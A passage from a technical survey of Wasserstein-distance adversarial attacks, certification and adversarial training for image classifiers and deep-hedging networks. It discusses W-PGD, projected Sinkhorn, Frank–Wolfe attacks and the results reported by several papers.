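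Using a different distance can bring certified accuracy closer to measured accuracy. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* considers shifts in colour, hue, and brightness and saturation, and adds noise to the parameters of these transformations instead of to individual pixels. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy stayed reasonably close to the measured accuracy of a noise-trained network for small shifts, and almost matched it for hue.

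### Sampling error and the dimension of an image

The other half of the reply concerns sampling error. A dataset of N random images differs from the population it came from, and Bai and colleagues use a general result on how fast the Wasserstein distance between the two shrinks:

$$\mathbb E\big[W_p(\hat P,P)\big]\le K\,N^{-1/n}.$$

Here P̂ is the dataset, P is the population, n is the number of pixel values in an image, and K is a constant that depends on p and n. If the training and test sets are each within ε of the population, they are within 2ε of each other, so accuracy on the test set is at least the lowest accuracy in a ball of radius 2ε around the training set.

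For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, the factor is

$$50{,}000^{-1/3072}\approx 0.9965.$$

With a single image the factor would be 1, so the other 49,999 images improve the guarantee by about a third of a percent. Halving the factor would take 2^3072 times as many images. The matching probability bound is just as weak. Unless K is extremely large, it starts to rule out a distance of 8/255 only when N is around 10^4619.

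Photographs fill only a small part of pixel space, so the true distance may shrink faster than this, but it is still unlikely to be within the usual budgets. For the test set to lie within 8/255 of the training set at r = ∞, a typical test image would need a training image that close to it at every pixel value. The argument also requires matching class proportions, since otherwise the distance is infinite. CIFAR-10 is balanced by design, but a random sample generally isn't.

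Sampling error is much simpler to handle for a finished network. By the knapsack rule, the worst error rate in the ball depends only on each image's distance to its nearest misclassified point, which is one number per image. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the distribution of one number in a random sample can be from its distribution in the population. With 10,000 images, the share of images whose distance is below any threshold is within 1.4 percentage points of the population share, at all thresholds at once, with 95% confidence. The exact robust accuracy on the test set is therefore also within 1.4 points of the robust accuracy in a ball of the same radius around the population. This holds for every p and δ and any number of pixels, provided that the test images are independent random draws and were not used to choose the network.

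So W-PGD's 55.17% for Wang's network would imply a population robust accuracy of at most about 56.5%.

### Guarantees that don't depend on dimension

Training is harder because the network depends on the sample. In 2018 Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed that when a model is trained against a Wasserstein ball large enough to contain the population distribution, its worst-case loss in the ball is an upper bound on its true loss. According to *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024), this bound deteriorates exponentially as the dimension grows.

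Later work avoids the problem because the ball doesn't have to contain the population for the worst-case loss to exceed the true one. Most of these results use a radius proportional to 1/√N. For 50,000 images, 1/√N is 0.0045, about a seventh of 8/255. The constant in front can be large, however, and each result has its own conditions:

- Blanchet and colleagues obtained the first such rule, but only in the limit of large samples and for a fixed dimension.
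- Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, gave guarantees for finite samples. As Bai and colleagues describe them, they require Lipschitz losses and a population in which extreme values are rare. Pixel values between 0 and 1 satisfy the second condition.
- *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) points out that earlier results covered only orders from 1 to 2 and expected losses. It extends them to other orders and other measures of risk, for models that are linear in the input.
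- *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) notes that no earlier result had recovered the original exact bound at the 1/√N rate in a general setting. Its own theorems aim to do so for a broad class of models, including neural networks.

A W-PGD result does not guarantee anything about new data. The theorems bound the expected loss, not accuracy, and their bounds depend on the true worst-case loss in the ball, which an attack can only estimate from below.

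### What to report with the figure

An accuracy under a shared budget means little without its settings. These are the ones a reader needs:

| Setting | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Order p | Le and colleagues' 2025 attacks left Wang's large network at 28.60% for p = 1, 41.80% for p = 2 and 71.02% for p = ∞ |
| Norm r | The same δ permits very different changes at r = 2 and r = ∞ |
| Budget δ | The order of Wang's and Gowal's networks reverses between 4/255 and 8/255 |
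| Loss | A poor choice can leave W-PGD weaker than a pointwise attack |
| Pairing rule | Own-image pairing and exact matching can send the attack along different paths |
| Number and size of steps | Too few steps may leave budget unused |
| Dataset size | It determines the sampling error and how far one image can move |

A report of accuracy under attack should also give the clean accuracy. Bai and colleagues prefer the ratio of attacked to clean accuracy, but using the ratio can change the ranking. In the first table, Rebuffi's network has 47.97% accuracy under attack, compared with 46.58% for a smaller network by Sehwag and colleagues. The smaller network has the higher ratio, 0.55 compared with 0.52, because its clean accuracy is lower.

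## Training a model against the attack

One way to make a network resist attacks with a shared budget is to run such an attack during training and fit the network to the perturbed data. This is harder under a Wasserstein budget than under a pointwise one, because the attack requires information about the whole dataset, while each training step uses only a small batch.

### The min-max problem

Training solves the min-max problem from the first section, in which the attack is the inner maximization and the choice of the network's parameters θ is the outer minimization. The usual procedure alternates between perturbing the data to raise the loss with θ fixed and updating θ to lower the loss with the perturbed data fixed. If the attack finds the unique worst distribution in the ball, the update to θ uses the gradient of the worst-case loss. W-PGD may stop at a weaker distribution, in which case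 the update lowers an underestimate of the worst-case loss.

A pointwise attacker can perturb each batch separately. But in W-PGD, the sensitivity Υ and the factor that shrinks the displacements depend on every training image, and both change whenever θ changes. With 40,000 training images and batches of 512, an exact attack before each update would process about 78 times as many images as an attack on the batch alone.

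### Two schemes from 2023

In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Bai and colleagues proposed two ways round this. The first replaces the inner maximum with its linear approximation, which turns the attack into a penalty on the gradient norms:

$$\min_\theta\ \big\{\mathbb E_P[J(\theta,x,y)]+\delta\,\Upsilon\big\}.$$

To minimize this, the trainer needs the derivative of Υ with respect to θ:

$$\nabla_\theta\Upsilon=\Upsilon^{1-q}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|g_i\|_*^{q-1}\,\nabla_\theta\|g_i\|_*.$$

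The average on the right can be estimated from a batch, so only the factor Υ^(1−q) requires the whole dataset. Bai and colleagues compute this factor once per epoch (one pass through the training data), using the parameters from the end of the previous epoch. At p = 2 the factor is 1/Υ. If training has halved all the gradients since then, the old factor, and therefore the penalty's contribution to the update of θ, is half what it should be. At p = ∞ the factor is always 1, so it doesn't need to be computed.

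When p = 2 and the inputs have gradient norms 1, 1, 2 and 4, slightly reducing the largest norm lowers Υ four times as much as reducing one of the smallest by the same amount. The penalty therefore has the strongest effect on the images that the attacker would perturb most. Bai and colleagues print the derivative of the gradient norm with sign(g), which is correct only at r = ∞. At r = 2 it should use g/‖g‖₂.

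The second scheme moves every training image by the one-step displacement and trains on the shifted images. It also reuses the previous epoch's Υ, and here an outdated value changes the budget. If the gradients have halved since then, the displacements at p = 2 are half as long as intended, so the network trains against an attack of size δ/2.

Both schemes rely on the linear approximation, so they share its inaccuracy at larger budgets. The 2023 paper left both untested.

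### Fine-tuning robust networks

In their 2025 follow-up, Bai and colleagues used a multi-step attack instead. They started from TRADES, whose loss is the cross-entropy on clean images plus β times a measure of how much the network's outputs change under attack. They replaced the pointwise attack in the second term with an order-2 distributional one and set β to 6.

The attack uses the ReDLR loss, but training uses cross-entropy. ReDLR is flat on misclassified images, so a network trained on it would learn nothing from its errors.

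For each batch, the attacker runs 20 steps of W-PGD with the batch budget described earlier, δ × Υ_B/Υ. Estimating Υ takes a fresh sample of 4,000 images per batch, which adds about 39% to the 10,240 image gradients the attack uses. Bai and colleagues also tried smoothing the estimate with a moving average. The best run for each network was unsmoothed, but their tables contain exceptions to their claim that the unsmoothed version always did better.

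They applied the method to five networks that already resisted pointwise attacks, fine-tuning each for at most 20 epochs on only the original CIFAR-10 images. By comparison, Wang and colleagues had trained their network for 2,400 epochs on 20 million synthetic images. The table shows test accuracy before and after fine-tuning, with r = ∞ and δ = 8/255. Both attacks took 20 steps.

| Network | Clean | Pointwise PGD | W-PGD, p = 2 |
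|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| Chen and Lee | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| Gowal | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| Cui | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
| Wang | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

All five networks gained accuracy under W-PGD and lost clean accuracy. The abstract's claim that the method maintains pointwise robustness holds only for the first two, which had trained on the original images alone. The other three lost between 1.4 and 3.1 points of pointwise accuracy. Gowal's network lost 3.6 points of clean accuracy and 3.1 of pointwise accuracy but gained only 1.2 under W-PGD, a smaller change than attack settings alone can produce.

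The best choice of layers to train also varied by network. In all four configurations, training every layer of the TRADES network raised its accuracy under W-PGD, while training only the last layer lowered it. The best run for Cui's network trained only the last layer. Training all of that network's layers at the higher of two learning rates cut its clean accuracy to 64% or less.

Two features of the test may make the gains look larger than they are. Bai and colleagues selected the best epoch on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10's training set, which the original networks had probably been trained on. They also tested with the same kind of attack they trained against, so a network could have learned to resist W-PGD in particular. WDA would be a better test because it finds many errors that W-PGD misses.

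To protect pointwise accuracy, Bai and colleagues suggest training from scratch with both a pointwise and a distributional term in the loss. They leave this to future work because of the computation it would take.

### Hedging with little data

He and colleagues trained their hedging networks on a weighted sum of the losses on clean and attacked price paths, using WBPGD as the attack. They simulated 100,000 paths from the Heston model, in which a share's price and its variance both fluctuate, and divided them into training sets of different sizes. The table shows the average loss on a million new paths. The middle column is for networks trained against an attacker that could change both prices and variances.

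| Training paths | Adversarial training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.86 | 6.21 |
| 10,000 | 2.55 | 3.00 |
| 20,000 | 2.11 | 2.20 |
| 50,000 | 1.971 | 1.977 |
| 100,000 | 1.947 | 1.950 |

With 5,000 paths, adversarial training cut the mean loss by 54%, and the worst network's loss fell from 10.62 to 3.60. With 100,000 paths the advantage was only 0.003, for about ten times the computation. Results were similar on paths simulated with parameters up to 10% different from those used in training.

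The comparison at 5,000 paths favors adversarial training less than it appears to. He and colleagues chose the attack's δ and the weight on the clean loss using a validation set as large as the training set, so the method used 10,000 paths in all. Ordinary training on 10,000 paths gives a loss of 3.00, close to the method's 2.86. Their tables also omit pointwise adversarial training, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from sharing the budget.

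The gain also depends on the market model. Under the simpler Black–Scholes model, where the variance is constant, adversarial training with 5,000 paths lowered the loss only from 2.414 to 2.411.

These experiments provide little evidence about the mini-batch problem, because the gains were largest with 5,000 or 10,000 paths, and at those sizes one batch held the entire training set.

The best radius δ varied widely. For attacks on prices alone, it fell from 0.3 with 5,000 paths to 0.01 with 100,000, a factor of 30, whereas a radius proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of paths, would have shrunk by a factor of 4.5. Under Black–Scholes, the best values ranged from 0.01 down to 0.001. He and colleagues list this sensitivity as a limitation. Too large a δ can worsen performance when there is no attack. A network trained at δ = 0.1 on 100,000 paths had a loss of 1.98 without an attack,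 compared with 1.95 for ordinary training.

### The market-data test

He et al. also tested networks on the share prices of five companies. They trained the networks on two sets of simulated paths. One set used fixed parameters estimated from the 250 days before 8 March 2020. The other followed an earlier method, robust deep hedging, and drew its parameters from the range of estimates since 2008.

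The first test used one price path per company, starting on 9 March 2020. The table shows profit or loss, so higher is better.

| Training | Apple | Amazon | Berkshire | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fixed | −2.261 | −0.981 | −2.086 | −1.275 | −4.341 |
| Ordinary, varied | −0.830 | −0.849 | −0.281 | 0.026 | −0.223 |
| Adversarial, fixed | −0.579 | −0.291 | −0.127 | −0.459 | −0.564 |
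| Adversarial, varied | −0.739 | −0.860 | −0.294 | 0.199 | −0.144 |

An adversarially trained network did best for every company, but the test used only one path per company, which is very little evidence. He and colleagues acknowledged this and ran a second test on 300 windows of 30 days between March 2020 and September 2021. This table shows a risk-adjusted loss, so lower is better.

| Training | Apple | Amazon | Berkshire | Google | Microsoft |
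|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fixed | 0.292 | 0.297 | 0.199 | 0.261 | 0.327 |
| Ordinary, varied | 0.305 | 0.301 | 0.241 | 0.380 | 0.269 |
| Adversarial, fixed | 0.252 | 0.241 | 0.169 | 0.240 | 0.189 |
| Adversarial, varied | 0.308 | 0.315 | 0.244 | 0.397 | 0.278 |

Adversarial training again beat ordinary training for all five companies when the parameters were fixed, but it did worse for all five when they were varied. For Google, the combination that had done best on the single path now did worst. He et al. suggest that the old parameter ranges no longer matched the market. The second test is better than the first, but its overlapping windows cover only about a dozen separate 30-day periods.

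### Charging for movement

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi avoided the projection altogether in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. Their attacker has no fixed budget and instead pays a price γ for movement. For each training image x, the attacker solves

$$\max_{x'}\ \big\{J(\theta,x',y)-\gamma\,\|x'-x\|_2^2\big\}.$$

This needs no Υ, matching or common scaling factor, so the attacker can treat each image separately. The same penalty γ applies to every image, so images with larger gradients move further. If the loss is linear around each of the four inputs with gradient norms 1, 1, 2 and 4, an input with norm g moves g/(2γ). At γ = 11.7 the distances are 0.043, 0.043, 0.085 and 0.171, the same as under W-PGD at p = 2 and δ = 0.1.

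The method gives up control over the budget δ. If training halves all the gradients, the inputs move only half as far under the same penalty, and the network is trained against an attack of size 0.05. The trainer finds out the budget afterwards, by measuring how far the data moved.

In return, the method can give a certificate. For every γ ≥ 0, the worst-case average loss V(δ) in the order-2 ball satisfies

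$$V(\delta)\ \le\ \gamma\,\delta^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{x'}\big\{J(\theta,x',y_i)-\gamma\,\|x'-x_i\|_2^2\big\}.$$

In the example, this limits the rise in loss to 0.117 + 0.117 ≈ 0.235, the same as W-PGD's predicted rise. Doubling γ gives a bound of 0.293, which is still valid but looser.

The certificate requires the true maximum for each image. Gradient ascent can find it if the loss is smooth and γ is large enough for the penalty to outweigh the loss's upward curvature, because the expression in braces then has a single peak. Networks with ReLU units aren't smooth, and finding the worst point for them is NP-hard, so Sinha and colleagues used smoother units. On MNIST, their chosen γ gave a single peak for 98% of the training images. A large γ means a small budget, and for large budgets the method is only a heuristic and did worse than competing methods.

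The formula above covers a fixed dataset. A guarantee for the population adds an error term that shrinks like 1/√n. But Sinha and colleagues concede that this term may be too large for security-critical uses, and they leave it out of their plots.

### Learning the price during training

Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, let the price adjust itself. After attacking each batch, the trainer updates it by

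$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda-\eta_\lambda\,(\delta-\text{average cost of the batch's moves}),$$

where η_λ is a step size. The price rises when the moves cost more than δ on average and falls when they cost less. It carries information from one batch to the next, so the trainer needs no pass over the whole dataset.

The framework includes standard PGD training, TRADES and the related method MART as special cases in which any move longer than δ carries an infinite penalty. In practice, Bui and colleagues use a softer rule in which the penalty equals the distance moved up to δ, plus 1/τ times any distance beyond it. They recommend setting τ to twice the attack's step size. On CIFAR-10 this makes τ 4/255, so distance beyond δ is penalized about 64 times as heavily as distance within it.

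With that penalty, the attacker shifts little of the budget between images. By the end of training, 78% of the pixel changes exceeded δ, but none exceeded 1.1δ. In an order-2 ball, by contrast, up to a quarter of the images can move by 2δ. The method therefore loses the strict limit on perturbations and most of the freedom to shift budget between images.

Bui and colleagues' method still improved on the standard methods. With a large network on the full CIFAR-10 test set, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.12% to 52.98% for PGD training and from 53.82% to 54.45% for TRADES. The slightly larger perturbations don't explain all of the benefit. On a smaller network, their version of PGD training gained an average of 3.1 points across six strengths of PGD attack, while ordinary PGD training with δ raised to match gained 0.75 points.

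All of these tests used pointwise attacks, so they don't show whether the networks resist an attacker who shares one budget across inputs. Bui and colleagues also tried the fixed-penalty method of Sinha and colleagues but could not get reasonable performance from it.

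## The other Wasserstein attack, which moves pixel mass within one image

All the attacks described so far treat each image as one point in a dataset. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) instead applies the Wasserstein distance within a single image. It treats the image's brightness as mass spread over the pixels and measures a perturbation by how much mass moves and how far. In this *pixel-mass threat model* each image has its own budget, so the threat model is pointwise, but with an unusual way of measuring distance. Most work on it has been about finding a projection that works.

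### Brightness as mass

Divide an image's pixel values by their sum, so that the total is 1. Let x be the clean image in this form, z the altered one, and C_ij the distance between pixels i and j on the grid. A transport plan P says how much brightness P_ij moves from pixel i to pixel j, and the distance between the two images is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W(x,z)=\min_{P\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}C_{ij}P_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_jP_{ij}=x_i,\quad \sum_iP_{ij}=z_j.$$

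In colour images, brightness may move only within its own colour channel.

Take a black row with one white pixel in it, and compare three changes.

| Change | Largest pixel change | Euclidean length | Pixel-mass distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| White pixel moves 1 place | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| White pixel moves 3 places | 1 | 1.41 | 3 |
| A tenth of its brightness moves 1 place | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.1 |

At r = ∞, moving a white stroke by one pixel is as large a change as replacing the picture with its negative, and 32 times the usual budget of 8/255. In pixel-mass distance, the same move measures 1, where the maximum for a 28 by 28 image is about 38. The same pattern holds for real digits. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) shifted the MNIST test images by 5%, 10% and 20% of their width. The average pixel-mass distance was 1.0, 2.2 and 4.2, roughly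 in proportion to the shift, while the Euclidean distance rose from 5.2 to 8.1 to 10.3.

Wong and colleagues reduced a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3% with a budget of δ = 0.1, enough to move a tenth of the image's brightness by one pixel. Shifting the whole image by one pixel would take ten times that budget.

The Wasserstein distance also depends on the pattern of a change, which does not affect the pixelwise norms. In a 32 by 32 grey image with every pixel at 0.5, darkening every other pixel by 8/255 and brightening its neighbour by the same amount gives a distance of 0.031. Darkening the left half by 8/255 and brightening the right half by the same amount gives a distance of 0.50, because the brightness has to move 16 pixels instead of one.

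The original definition is flawed because it normalizes both images before comparing them, which puts a dimmed copy of an image at distance zero from that image. When Hu and colleagues divided the pixel values of every MNIST test image by 30, Wong and colleagues' hardened network misclassified 86% of the images, even though the change used none of the budget. Hu and colleagues therefore also required the altered image to keep the original's total brightness. The 2019 algorithm already met this requirement implicitly by rescaling its output.

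### Why the projection is a different problem

W-PGD projects a dataset by shortening each point's displacement, which works because a point can stop anywhere along its path. Wong and colleagues can't project an image this way because brightness can't stop halfway between two pixels. They also look for the image in the ball that is nearest to the gradient-stepped image w in Euclidean distance, which requires choosing which moves of brightness to keep.

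Three pixels in a row are enough to see this. Let the clean image be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and suppose the gradient step gives (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). The cheapest plan moves 0.2 across the first gap and 0.1 across the second, at a cost of 0.3. With δ = 0.15, the attacker could halve everything:

| Method | Result | Cost | Euclidean distance from w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve all the changes | (0.400, 0.350, 0.250) | 0.15 | 0.122 |
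| Nearest image in the ball | (0.375, 0.400, 0.225) | 0.15 | 0.106 |

The nearest image gives the middle pixel all of its intended brightness but the far pixel only a quarter, because moving brightness a shorter distance uses less of the Wasserstein budget. A solver has to work out such trade-offs for the whole image after every gradient step.

### Projected Sinkhorn, step by step

Wong and colleagues made this tractable by adding an entropic term, like the one that blurs the matching of datasets. They minimize

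$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w-z\|_2^2+\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$$

over both the image z and the plan P. The rows of P must sum to x, its columns to z, and its cost may not exceed δ. A large λ gives the distance to w more weight and the entropy less.

The entropy fixes the form of the answer. Every entry of the best plan is

$$P_{ij}=\exp(\alpha_i+\beta_j-\psi C_{ij}-1),$$

where the *dual variables* α, β and ψ each look after one constraint. There is an α for every source pixel and a β for every destination, while the single number ψ is the price of transport. An image with n pixels has n² plan entries but only 2n + 1 dual variables. The algorithm repeats three updates until they settle:

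1. Set each αᵢ so that row i sums to xᵢ:
$$\alpha_i=\log x_i-\log\sum_j\exp(\beta_j-\psi C_{ij}-1).$$
2. Set each βⱼ so that column j sums to zⱼ. With Sⱼ = Σᵢ exp(αᵢ − ψC_ij − 1), this gives
$$\beta_j=\lambda w_j-\mathcal W\big(\lambda S_j e^{\lambda w_j}\big),$$
where 𝒲 is the Lambert function, the number u that solves ueᵘ = v for a given v.
3. Adjust the price with one step of Newton's method:
$$\psi\leftarrow\max\left(0,\ \psi+\frac{\sum C_{ij}P_{ij}-\delta}{\sum C_{ij}^2P_{ij}}\right).$$

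The first two are *block updates*, each of which solves exactly for one group of variables while holding the others fixed. The third increases ψ when the plan's transport cost exceeds the budget. For example, if all the moves have length 1 and the transport cost is 0.14 against a budget of 0.10, ψ increases by 0.04/0.14 ≈ 0.29. At the end, the projected image is zⱼ = wⱼ − βⱼ/λ.

A full-size ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so a transport plan that can move brightness between any two of them has over 22 billion entries. Wong and colleagues used *local transport*, which moves each pixel's brightness only within its neighbourhood. With 5 by 5 neighbourhoods, the plan has at most 3.8 million entries, and the computation grows in proportion to image size. Every local plan is also a valid global plan, so the attack stays within the budget.

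### What the entropic term does to the answer

The projection is approximate, according to the abstract of the 2019 paper. For example, suppose a two-pixel clean image is (0.7, 0.3) and a gradient step changes it to (0.3, 0.7), which is 0.4 away. With δ = 0.1, the projection should land at distance 0.1 from the clean image. With δ = 0.6, the stepped image is already inside the ball, so the projection should leave it unchanged. The table shows where the entropic version lands.

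| λ | Distance at δ = 0.1 | Distance at δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.266 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.366 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.396 |
| Exact projection | 0.100 | 0.400 |

At λ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the plan moves a mass of 0.0885 to the right and 0.0115 to the left. Both moves count against the budget even though they partly cancel, so the plan uses the whole budget but changes the image by only 0.077.

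Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) ran this kind of test in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, using two random images of 400 values at a distance of 0.797. Projecting onto a ball of radius 0.5 should have given a distance of 0.5, but projected Sinkhorn gave 0.267, 0.402 and 0.437 with three successively weaker entropic terms. Projecting onto a ball of radius 1.0 should have changed nothing, since the image was already inside it, but projected Sinkhorn reduced the distance to between 0.356 and 0.555. Weakening the entropic term increased the number of iterations at radius 0.5 from 28 to 205, and weakening it once more caused numerical problems. The β update contains exp(λwⱼ), which is one place an overflow could occur.

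The error repeats at every step of an attack. Each projection moves the image back towards the clean one, even when the image is already within budget, so an attack with small steps stays near its starting point. Wu and colleagues found that projected Sinkhorn barely lowered accuracy unless the steps were very large.

Their CIFAR-10 comparison below shows the accuracy of a network from the 2019 paper under each attack. "Exact projection" and "Frank–Wolfe" are their own attacks.

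| δ | Projected Sinkhorn, λ = 3,000 | Projected Sinkhorn, λ = 10,000 | Exact projection | Frank–Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 93.0% | 89.9% | 30.3% | 33.5% |
| 0.002 | 91.3% | 84.5% | 10.5% | 13.6% |
| 0.003 | 89.5% | 78.3% | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| 0.005 | 85.7% | 65.6% | 3.4% | 3.7% |

The 2019 paper used λ = 3,000, and the method broke down numerically at λ = 20,000. A budget of 0.005 allows half a percent of the image's brightness to move by one pixel. With that budget, the exact attack does about as much damage as Wong and colleagues reported at 0.1, so the original attack made the network look roughly twenty times as robust as it was.

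Adversarial training against projected Sinkhorn also produced less robust networks. On MNIST at δ = 0.5, a network that Wu and colleagues trained against their Frank–Wolfe attack kept 59.7% accuracy under all three attacks, while one trained against projected Sinkhorn kept 0.6%. On CIFAR-10 at δ = 0.005, the gap was smaller, 56.8% to 41.2%.

The approximation also gave a false impression of the attack. Wu and colleagues found that accurate attacks change only a few pixels, whereas Wong and colleagues had seen perturbations that traced the shapes of objects in the image. Wu and colleagues reproduced those shapes by increasing the entropic regularization.

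### Projecting the plan exactly

Wu and colleagues removed the entropy term by optimizing the transport plan P directly. The column sums of P give the altered image, so the loss is a function of P, and its gradient with respect to P_ij is the loss gradient at the destination pixel j. The attacker takes a gradient step on P, which gives a table G, and then looks for the valid plan nearest to G. A valid plan has nonnegative entries, row sums equal to x, and a transport cost of at most δ.

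For a given multiplier ψ, the projection subtracts ψC_ij from every entry of G, then restores each row's required sum by subtracting the same amount from all its entries and setting any that would go negative to zero. The plan's transport cost never rises as ψ increases, so bisection can find the right value of ψ.

For example, take the clean image (0.7, 0.3) again, with δ = 0.1. Suppose that brightening the second pixel raises the loss, and that the gradient step adds 0.5 to both entries in the second column. The plan starts with all brightness in place, so

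$$G=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.5\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

For prices below 0.5, the row adjustment moves (0.5 − ψ)/2 from the first pixel to the second. Wu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the price, which is 2.3 here. The search begins halfway:

| Price tried | Brightness moved | Next |
|---|---|---|
| 1.150 | 0 | Lower the price |
| 0.575 | 0 | Lower |
| 0.288 | 0.106 | Raise |
| 0.431 | 0.034 | Lower |
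| 0.359 | 0.070 | Lower |

The bisection converges to ψ = 0.3, where exactly 0.1 of the pixel mass moves and the image becomes (0.6, 0.4). Fifteen halvings determine ψ to within 0.0001, and the method also typically needed fifteen in the experiments. Projected Sinkhorn took between 33 and 116 iterations on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and each iteration was 5 to 7 times slower.

"Exact" refers to finding the nearest plan rather than the nearest image. The set of reachable images is the same for both. When Wu and colleagues used their method to minimize the distance to a given image, it gave the correct answers in the random-image test, 0.500 and 0.797.

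### Frank–Wolfe, which needs no projection

The Frank–Wolfe method, from 1956, never leaves the allowed set. At each step the attacker replaces the loss with its linear approximation, finds the valid plan P̂ that maximizes it, and moves part of the way there:

$$P\leftarrow(1-\eta)P+\eta\hat P.$$

A weighted average of two valid plans is also valid, so the update needs no projection. Wu and colleagues set η to 2/(t + 1) at step t, so the first step goes all the way to P̂ and each later step goes a smaller fraction of the way.

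Finding P̂ is a linear program whose solution can be very sensitive to rounding error, as the same two pixels show. Suppose the loss rises by 1 for each unit of brightness moved from the first pixel to the second, and each unit moved incurs a penalty. If the penalty is below 1, all 0.7 of the first pixel's brightness moves, and if it is above 1, none does. The right amount, 0.1, is a solution only when the penalty is exactly 1, and then every other amount is equally good. A small rounding error can therefore produce a plan far over budget, which makes the adversarial example invalid.

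Adding a small entropic term fixes this. The best plan then has the same form as in Partial Sinkhorn, except that each image has its own Lagrange multiplier. With the weight of 0.001 that Wu and colleagues gave the entropic term, exactly 0.1 of mass moves out of the first pixel when the multiplier is 1.0018, and a slightly different multiplier changes that amount only slightly. Entropy does less harm here than in projected Sinkhorn because it only blurs the target of each step and doesn't pull the image back to the centre.

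Each iteration ran 2 to 3 times faster than an iteration of the exact projection. The attack was slightly weaker, which Wu and colleagues attributed to the remaining entropy and an untuned step schedule.

More recent tests of Frank–Wolfe attacks use simpler budgets. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, limited the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Under that limit, the solution to the linear problem is to change only the value with the largest gradient. On a CIFAR-10 network with 94.37% clean accuracy and a budget of 64/255, ten Frank–Wolfe steps reduced accuracy to 92.08%, compared with 94.19% for PGD, and took about a hundredth of the time. Frank–Wolfe changed 2.8 values on average and PGD changed 2,957, so this version of PGD was badly suited to a budget under which it is better to change a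 few values by a large amount.

I would not rely on their result for a vision transformer, because it looks like a copying error. The accuracies for ten Frank–Wolfe steps and the number of changed values are identical to those of the other network at all four budgets.

### Clamping the pixel values

Moving brightness into a pixel that is already white pushes its value above 1. Clamping the value to 1 doesn't break a pixelwise budget, but it removes brightness from the image, so under a pixel-mass budget the result can be further from the clean image.

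Suppose five pixels in a row have values 1.0, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the budget is 0.1. The attacker uses the whole budget by moving 0.2 from the second pixel to the first, at a normalized cost of 0.2/2 = 0.1. The values are then 1.2, 0.3, 0, 0 and 0.5. Clamping the first value to 1.0 reduces the total from 2.0 to 1.8. After renormalizing, the last pixel has 27.8% of the brightness, up from 25%, and the increase has to come from three pixels away. The Wasserstein distance from the original is now 0.139, which is 39% over budget.

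Hu and colleagues found that clamping rarely pushed the 2019 attack over its budget, because the attack often used less than half of that budget. With attacks that reached the edge of the ball, clamping put images over budget by 50% on average, and by more than 200% in some cases.

Their remedy was to build the limit into the projection. They add the constraint zⱼ ≤ r, where r is the normalized value of a fully white pixel, and give each pixel another dual variable φⱼ to enforce it:

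$$\phi_j=\max\big(0,\ \lambda(w_j-r)-\beta_j\big),\qquad z_j=w_j-\frac{\beta_j+\phi_j}{\lambda}.$$

If a pixel would exceed the limit, φⱼ cancels the excess and zⱼ equals r. Otherwise φⱼ is zero and nothing changes. The paper defines r as 1 divided by the total brightness of w, but the divisor should be the clean image's total brightness, since the algorithm multiplies by that total to restore the scale.

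The loop stops only when the plan is at most 1% over budget and the total brightness is within 0.01 of the correct value. With the extra constraint, a run on MNIST took 78 minutes instead of 34. Starting each projection from the dual variables of the previous one reduced the time to 38 minutes.

Wu and colleagues enforced the pixel range once, at the end, with a separate solver that satisfies both constraints. This step weakened the attack somewhat. On MNIST at δ = 0.1, it raised accuracy under their exact attack from 42.6% to 63.4%, because so many pixels in a white digit are already at the limit. They did not enforce the pixel range for projected Sinkhorn, which was still far weaker.

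Enforcing limits during the attack usually works better than repairing the result afterwards. Recent evidence comes from another kind of budget. In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) limited both the sum of the pixel changes and the largest single change. Attacks that enforced both limits at every step kept up to 88 percentage points more of their success than attacks whose finished perturbations were clipped. Clipping discards the excess change, whereas an attack that enforces the limits at every step can move it to other pixels. Like the exact projection of Wu and colleagues, their projection finds a single number by bisection.

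### Better steps

The 2019 attack was weak partly because of its gradient steps, separately from its projection. It followed the sign of the gradient, with a step size suited to pixel values. Hu and colleagues followed the gradient itself and let one step change a pixel by up to 6% of the image's total brightness. The table shows results for a CIFAR-10 network that Wong and colleagues had hardened against their own attack. The budgets are multiplied by the number of pixels.

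| Attack | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original steps | 82% | 82% | 81% |
| Larger steps | 70% | 55% | 23% |
| Larger steps along the gradient | 35% | 20% | 9% |

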